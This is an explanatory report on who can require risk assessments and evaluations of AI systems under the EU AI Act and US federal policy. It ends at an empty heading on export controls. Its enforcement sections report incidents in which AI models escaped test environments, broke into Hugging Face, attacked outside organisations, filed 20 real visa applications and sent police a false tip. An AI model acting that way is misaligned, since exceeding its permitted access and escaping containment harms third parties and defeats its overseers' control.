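# Who can require risk assessments and evaluations of high-risk AI systems

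## What does a power to require AI assessments consist of?

An assessment mandate is a legal duty to examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system for the harm it could do, or to let someone else examine it. Governments impose these duties on the companies that build AI systems and on the companies and public agencies that use them, and some duties are much more demanding than others. A Canadian federal department must complete a scored questionnaire before automating decisions about people, as Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*. In Europe, a company that offers one of the most capable AI models may have to let officials test the model itself.

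Much of the legal vocabulary comes from the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in 2026. Its rules for the most capable models already apply. Those for sensitive uses such as hiring will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Risk assessment, evaluation and audit

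A program that ranks job applicants might read their CVs, compare them with the job description or with past hiring data, and give the recruiter a shortlist. The recruiter may overrule it, but its scores are still a primary input to the decision. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance warns that such a tool could give lower rankings to applicants of a certain gender or applicants with disabilities.

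The AI Act divides responsibility for the tool between two parties, the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines the provider as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. A software firm that sells the ranking tool is therefore a provider, and the supermarket chain that buys it is a deployer. A chain that builds a tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer.

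A risk assessment is a documented judgment of what harm the system could do, how likely that harm is and what someone is doing about it. Irigoyen and colleagues split the work into identifying hazards and then analysing their likelihood and severity. For the ranking tool, an assessor might write that past hires were mostly men, that the tool may therefore score women lower, that this could deny thousands of applicants an interview, and that the provider has removed certain data fields in response. The assessor can write this without running the tool. There is also no agreed method for calculating risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines provide a method. Damage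 to a right such as non-discrimination is hard to quantify in any case.

An evaluation tests what a system does by running it. For a system that ranks job applicants, an evaluator could submit the same CV many times, changing only the applicant's name, and count how often a woman's name lowers the rank. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how an assessment should lead to such a test. Assessors identify the harm and decide how much of it is unacceptable. The evaluator then chooses a way to measure the harm, sets a threshold, and runs the system repeatedly with the same model, instructions and tools. The failure rate informs the decision to deploy the system, block it or send its output to a human for review.

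An audit checks conduct against a stated rule or a company's own published commitments. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly holds that an audit should compare behaviour with standards fixed in advance. The auditor of the ranking tool would check whether the provider ran the bias test that the rule prescribes, recorded the result and acted on it. The auditor may repeat the test but does not have to. So a tool can pass an audit and still discriminate. If the rule covers sex but not disability, a provider can comply in full while the tool ranks disabled applicants last.

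Sources do not always use these terms as defined above. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) uses "algorithmic audit" for the analysis of data sets, models and real-world outcomes for discrimination, which is closer to an evaluation. The AI Act, by contrast, uses "evaluation" for what is in substance an audit. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that suspects a system of being dangerous evaluates its compliance with all the Act's requirements, and this is an audit whether or not anyone runs the system. It is therefore safer to classify a statutory duty by what it requires someone to do than by the statute's name for it.

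### The six elements of a mandate

Every mandate has a legal source, a body that holds the power, a trigger, a party that carries out the assessment, a degree of access for that party, and consequences. Two laws that both "require AI assessments" can differ on all six.

The legal source of a requirement determines who must follow it. The AI Act, as a regulation, binds both private companies and public bodies. Canada's questionnaire rests on a government directive that covers federal projects, so a private employer there can ignore it. Official guidance is not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state this and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Voluntary standards have even less force, however detailed they are.

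Which body holds the power often depends on the sector. EU states designate market surveillance authorities, which check products and AI systems already on sale. The European Commission's *Article 74* assigns this role normally to the financial supervisor for a bank's credit-scoring system, and to a data protection authority or a similarly independent body for police systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

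Four kinds of trigger for an assessment are common. A use trigger applies to every system meant for a listed purpose, such as hiring. A computing trigger applies once a developer has used a given amount of computation to train a model. A revenue trigger exempts firms with low revenue, whatever they build. An incident trigger applies once something has gone wrong, or when there is good reason to think that it will. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes deaths, damage to critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking tool that unlawfully screened out women could well qualify. Use and computing triggers can require an assessment before any harm occurs, whereas an incident trigger usually requires one afterwards.

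The provider, the deployer, a hired outsider or the authority's own staff may carry out the assessment. What they can find depends heavily on their access, which ranges from reading documents, through sending queries to a running system, to inspecting source code and interviewing engineers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two proposals that call for very different levels of access for outside evaluators. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people involved. The other proposal is a scale of assurance levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4, which from AAL-2 upward calls for deep access over engagements of at least several months.

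Consequences range from publicity to prohibition. Canada publishes the completed questionnaires, and its Treasury Board can suspend a project whose managers ignored the procedure.

### Coverage by use and coverage by capability

Legislators have two main ways of deciding which AI to cover. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the AI Act uses both, regulating systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

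A high-risk AI system, in the first of these senses, is one that a law singles out for stricter duties because of what people use it for. The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs a third-party check. The Act also covers systems intended for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

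Small differences in purpose can therefore determine whether a system is high-risk. In the Commission's employment examples, a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a job seeker and shows the result to nobody else is not. Software that only checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register falls under recruitment, but is not high-risk because of an exception for narrow procedural tasks.

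The provider makes this classification first, under the authorities' supervision, and has an obvious interest in the result. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider that chooses how to measure risk can pick a method that puts its system below the threshold, which they call "risk hacking". The concern seems well founded, since a provider that wrongly exempts itself also avoids the assessment most likely to reveal the mistake.

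Classification by capability is based on the model itself, whatever its purpose. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The European Commission's *Article 51* places such a model in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that can spread through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capability once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers. Several US laws set the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26.

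Computation is only a proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. A computation threshold also confines the duties to a few firms, since a training run at the EU threshold costs tens of millions, according to guidance from the European Commission. However, better algorithms extract more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Article 51 therefore directs the Commission to amend it when necessary.

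Neither method can replace the other. A list of uses doesn't cover a model that could help someone build a weapon if no provider names that as its purpose. The ranking tool can treat applicants unfairly even if training it took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations, so a computing threshold would leave it out.

The two methods also overlap, because a model is the trained component and a system is the product built around it. Suppose a developer trains a model above the threshold and sells it inside an office assistant, which it advertises as suitable for any task. The model falls into the systemic-risk class because of its capability. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the assistant is high-risk as well, because a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable is taken to intend high-risk uses unless it consistently excludes them. On this reading, terms of service that forbid use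 in hiring do not sufficiently exclude that use if the marketing shows a recruiter sorting CVs.

Another company can also create the overlap. If the developer has properly excluded hiring but an employer uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the employer has changed the system's intended purpose and may take on a provider's duties. The model's developer still keeps its own duties. An evaluator of the model might test whether it gives useful help with a cyberattack, while an evaluator of the hiring system might test whether it ranks equally qualified people differently. A good result on one test is almost no evidence of a good result on the other. The same body can still supervise both the model and the system, because the European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office exclusive authority over certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

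### Four powers that are easy to confuse

Ministers or journalists who say that a regulator "can have AI systems tested" may be referring to any of four legal powers.

The mildest power is the power to demand information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request the documentation that the provider of a general-purpose model has to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state in the request its legal basis, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. An authority with an equivalent power over the ranking tool could obtain every bias test the provider had run, but if the provider had run none, the authority would learn little beyond that fact.

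A power to order a company to assess itself fills this gap by creating new evidence. The AI Act makes this a standing requirement for providers of high-risk systems, who must identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life. However, the evidence still comes from the company, which has the most to lose from a bad result.

Some laws therefore require an outside evaluator. Canada requires external peer review for projects in its highest risk tier, and the EU requires certain products to pass a third-party check, called a conformity assessment, before sale. The authority then receives an outsider's report but has not examined the system itself. How far it can rely on the report depends on who chose the evaluator, who paid and what the evaluator could see.

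Finally, an authority may test the system itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, using its own staff or independent experts appointed by the Commission. These experts act on the Commission's behalf, unlike an assessor that a company is ordered to hire. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) mentions access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity. This precaution is sensible because a developer that could read the test questions could prepare the model for them.

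In some cases, EU law requires regulators to use less intrusive powers first. The AI Office may test a model to check compliance only if the information it has demanded is insufficient, though it may investigate systemic risk without demanding information first. For high-risk systems such as the ranking tool, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to documentation and to training and testing data. They can see source code only if they need it to judge conformity and if checks based on the provider's data and documents have not settled the question.

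None of the four powers lets an authority block or withdraw an AI system. A legislature has to grant that power separately, as the EU has done. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a system non-compliant must require the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system itself. For general-purpose models, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the 2026 implementing regulation also permits an interim order that keeps a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, provided there is a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage. Many public bodies that evaluate AI models elsewhere have no comparable power. They can tell a developer that its model is dangerous,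 but the developer decides whether to release it.

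## What can European Union authorities require?

European Union authorities have assessment powers over both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but only the powers over models are fully in use. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable models, test them and fine their providers. The duties for high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, do not apply yet because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, postponed them.

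The Omnibus moved the start date for the uses on the Act's list, including hiring, credit scoring and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It gave AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, an extra year, until 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that the technical standards for providers were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures.

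The delay does more than postpone the rules, because systems already on the market on the start date are mostly exempt. A ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A private vendor therefore has some reason to release early and avoid redesigns.

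### High-risk systems before sale

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under Article 6, a provider may exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to judge them on matters such as their performance at work. The ranking tool does this, so its provider could not claim the exemption.

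A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The original registration form included a short summary of those reasons. The European Union's Omnibus deleted that item, so the public can see which exemption a provider relies on but not why. National authorities can still demand the full record.

The Omnibus also narrowed the conditions under which AI in regulated products counts as high-risk. Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, lift software that shortens waiting times would normally not be a safety component, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would be.

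Article 9 requires the provider to manage the risks of a high-risk system on a continuing basis. This covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways. After sale, the provider must also account for what it learns from monitoring the system in use. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable.

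Most of this work is risk assessment, but Article 9 also requires an evaluation. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds that were set in advance and suit the system's intended purpose. For the ranking tool, one threshold might be the largest acceptable gap between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women. The Act does not set this number, so two providers of similar tools could choose quite different limits and both pass their own tests.

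Testing a tool for discrimination requires sensitive data. To find out whether the tool ranks disabled applicants lower, an evaluator has to know which applicants are disabled, but EU data protection law restricts the use of health data. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers but does not require them to run any test.

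Before sale, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out. A minority of systems need a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU state has authorised to do this work.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment | Start date |
|---|---|---|
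| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, borders, courts | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies recognised standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The party named in the product law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
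| Machinery | The party named in the EU's machinery regulation | 2 August 2028 |

In the internal procedure, the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its development process matches that documentation. The provider can therefore supply the ranking tool to employers before anyone outside the company has run it. The Commission may extend the notified-body requirement to other listed uses by delegated act.

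The procedure is stricter for biometric systems. A notified body must examine the system if recognised standards do not exist or the provider has applied only part of them. The notified body can demand further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

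For regulated products, the amended Article 43 makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that the product law already prescribes. Adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If the product law lets manufacturers who follow standards assess their own products, they may still do so, but only if they have also applied standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The Commission can also lift particular AI Act duties where a product law offers at least equal protection, and must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

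Almost none of this arrangement still applies to machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where few provisions apply directly, and instructed the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The Commission still has to adopt those requirements, which will largely determine how demanding the assessment of an AI-controlled industrial robot is.

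### Assessments by deployers and after modifications

Some deployers must do their own assessment. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most listed systems. The duty also covers any deployer using a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. A city council that buys the ranking tool therefore has this duty, but an ordinary supermarket chain that buys it does not, even though hiring is on the list.

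The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and what happens if the harm occurs. This is a risk assessment rather than an evaluation. The deployer takes into account the provider's information, so it may well miss a fault that the provider missed.

In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and comments are open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not require them to wait for the authority's approval. If a deployer has already carried out a data protection impact assessment, the Omnibus lets it refer to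 that assessment or copy parts of it.

Developers also update AI systems often, and a conformity assessment is useful only while it describes the system in use. The Act therefore requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the provider of the ranking tool has documented in advance how the tool will keep learning from new hiring data, and within what limits, the original assessment covers that learning. An unplanned change that makes the rankings less accurate could require a new assessment.

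A company that modifies another provider's system and takes on the provider's duties may know very little about how the original system works. Under the European Union's amended Article 25, the original provider must hand over the necessary documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a general-purpose software vendor would have little reason not to do so.

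### What national authorities can inspect and test

After sale, responsibility passes mainly to the market surveillance authorities. They can access documentation, data sets and, as a last resort, source code. They also have the general powers of EU product regulators, including the power to make unannounced inspections and the power to obtain a product under a cover identity to examine and reverse-engineer it. Article 74 allows them to exercise these two powers remotely. For example, an authority could presumably open a customer account under an assumed name, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the rankings.

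An Article 79 order to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system can lead to action across the EU. If the provider does not act and the national authority provisionally bans the system, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If none of them objects, the ban counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must also take suitable measures.

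Article 82 also lets the authority order measures against a high-risk system that complies with every requirement if an evaluation finds that it still presents a risk.

Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly exempt themselves. If an authority has sufficient reason to believe that a supposedly exempt system is high-risk, it must examine the classification. It can then require the provider to comply with all the high-risk duties, and it must fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them. This only partly addresses the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe, because the authority must first have a reason for suspicion, and the shorter registration form gives it less information.

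Fundamental rights bodies, such as national equality bodies and data protection authorities, have a more limited role under Article 77. In the original Act, they could demand documentation about listed high-risk systems directly. The amended text is broader, covering any information or documentation held under the Act, but they now request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary.

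These bodies can also ask for a system to be tested. Suppose an equality body receives complaints that the ranking tool puts disabled applicants last, and the documentation does not show whether this is unlawful discrimination. The body can send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for a test. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Article 77 allows a test only when the documentation is insufficient, so a provider with thorough but misleading records might delay it.

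### Duties for the most capable models

General-purpose models with systemic risk follow a different timetable. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models already on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. It requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and other security threats.

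The Act contains no list of required tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote under the AI Office's supervision in 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Providers that sign the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while others must do so by other means. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

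Signatories commit to testing for four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They report the results to the AI Office. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find anyone suitable. "Suitable" is hard to define, and the AI Office held a workshop on the question. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the workshop.

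The Omnibus slightly weakened the code's legal position by removing a power from Article 56. The Commission could have used that power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, extending its reach beyond the signatories. The Commission must still assess whether the code covers the duties in Article 55 and publish the result.

### How the AI Office can enforce those duties

Christoph explains that the AI Office could engage with providers only informally during the first year of these duties. It gained the power to compel them on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models to report violations.

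Enforcement will usually begin with a request for information under Article 91, and the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider beforehand. The Office can request the results of the provider's own evaluations, but the response is unlikely to reveal a danger that those evaluations missed.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose AI model to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate EU-level risks. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

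The Office can open a systemic-risk investigation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, which is the one trigger the law specifically mentions. The panel has 60 independent experts and, according to the European Commission, also advises on evaluation methods.

The Commission may appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate the model. Besides source code and the model's weights, it can request access through an application programming interface, the connection through which software normally sends queries to a model. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, the Commission can set minimum technical conditions, such as speed, in its decision requesting access. This prevents a provider from formally granting access but allowing too few queries for a large test. Evaluators may also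 inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with the model.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding instead of taking further action.

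The Commission can fine a provider without first conducting an evaluation. Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches of the rules, including refusing to supply information or to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the 3% ceiling would exceed 9 billion euros for Alphabet. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response.

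### Systems built on a provider's own model

The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems that providers build on their own models. Under the amended Article 75 of the AI Act, this authority also covers systems built on a model from another company in the same group, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. For example, the AI Office oversees a chatbot made by the company that trained its model, but a national authority normally oversees a start-up's chatbot built on the same model.

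The AI Office's exclusive role has exceptions. National authorities keep control of AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and of certain systems provided by financial institutions, police forces and border authorities. They also supervise the provider's customers, unless those customers belong to the provider's corporate group. If an employer misuses a developer's own AI assistant to rank job applicants, the AI Office may investigate the developer, but the national authority deals with the employer.

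For these systems, the Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority and some additional ones. It can order a company to provide access to a system, explain how it works, and preserve data and documents. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company resists an order, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it complies. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains no comparable power to enter premises, so officials may find it easier to get evidence about a developer's chatbot than about the model inside it.

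The Office is also responsible for the conformity assessment of these systems before sale when the Act requires a third party to do it. Given the exceptions for products and critical infrastructure, this will mostly concern biometric systems. The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays for them.

A national authority that suspects that one of these systems does not comply with the rules can send the AI Office a reasoned request to assess it. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, much longer than the 15 working days a provider may have to correct a non-compliant system.

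### The first requests to AI developers

The AI Office began using its powers over models within weeks. In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* calls these demands the EU's first step to enforce the Act.

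Two incidents that became public in the summer soon made the requests more specific. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked both companies for information. On the same day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control.

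*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

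In November the Commission sent further questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute. Euronews raised this question about models that escape a test environment in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers both incidents. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and the Act's preamble refers to measures throughout the model's lifecycle. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing'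 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption's wording supports the lawyers' reading, at least for a model that no customer can yet use. But under that reading, a developer could keep a dangerous model in-house for months, and the AI Office would have no clear right to examine it until release, even if the model had already attacked a European company. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and they are likely to do so only if a provider challenges a Commission decision.

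Civil society groups want the Commission to do more than request information. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. The AI Office has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

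The Commission does not appear to have ordered an Article 92 evaluation of any model by 6 December 2026. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. In response, a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc. This is strong evidence that the Commission had not ordered an evaluation of either company's models, but it does not rule out an unannounced evaluation of another provider's model.

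While that review continues, the AI Office would struggle to justify an evaluation on the compliance ground, because it must first find the replies insufficient. It could begin investigating systemic risk without that finding, as soon as it had consulted the Board.

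## What can the United States federal government require?

No federal body in the United States has a general power to order an evaluation of a frontier model. A US developer that turns federal testers away usually breaks no law, whereas the EU's AI Office can seek a fine against a developer that refuses to let it test a model. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements and, since October 2026, on a White House demand for incident reports, with no stated penalty for noncompliance. Older laws give some agencies powers over AI in particular sectors, such as medicine and banking. Members of Congress have proposed several bills to create a broader power, but Congress has not enacted any.

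### From compulsory reports to voluntary review

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to a general mandate. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

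The order entitled officials to see the results of companies' tests but not to run their own. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it never finalised the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness. An earlier version proposed a 90-day review, and the final order allows 30 days.

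The executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give early access to "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure firms.

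Unlike a computing threshold, this test measures capability directly. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might fall outside the review if it were poor at hacking. Outsiders also cannot check the threshold, because it is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, and that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

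The order also expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). A developer can therefore decline the review, or release its model once the 30 days are over even if the testers found a serious problem. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) nevertheless advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, and suggests that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

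The administration finalised the testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it as of September, CBS News reported. The public therefore could not see what participating developers had agreed to or what the tests involved.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits among the accord's commitments, along with protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. An audit under the accord could be as thorough as one required by law, but a company can stop taking part in the accord.

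### The demand for incident reports

Within two weeks the White House was talking about compulsion. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and used the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications. Philadelphia police also reported a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

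The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced days earlier, responded that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

The legal basis for this requirement is unclear. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers and to the government's responsibility for national security, but cites no statute. It also names no penalty for a company that fails to report an incident. Other laws might still apply to a particular incident, for instance if a company lied to federal investigators. But a general duty to report incidents, with fines for companies that don't comply, would normally need an act of Congress.

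The task force later put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, according to Hoefer, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Even if every company complies, the reporting process starts only once the developer notices an incident. Anthropic, for example, found the visa applications in late September, although the model had submitted the first one in May.

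### CAISSI and its independence

The government's main public centre for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The centre tests models under agreements with their developers and cannot compel a company to provide a model.

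The centre is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, has since been acting director. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

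In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

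Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

A better-funded centre might test more models and still lose the freedom to announce that a model is dangerous. The White House negotiates the voluntary agreements with developers, so it has a reason to avoid a public dispute with them. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed a finding. Publication matters more because the centre cannot block a model, so public pressure may be the only consequence of ignoring its warning.

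### Export controls as indirect leverage

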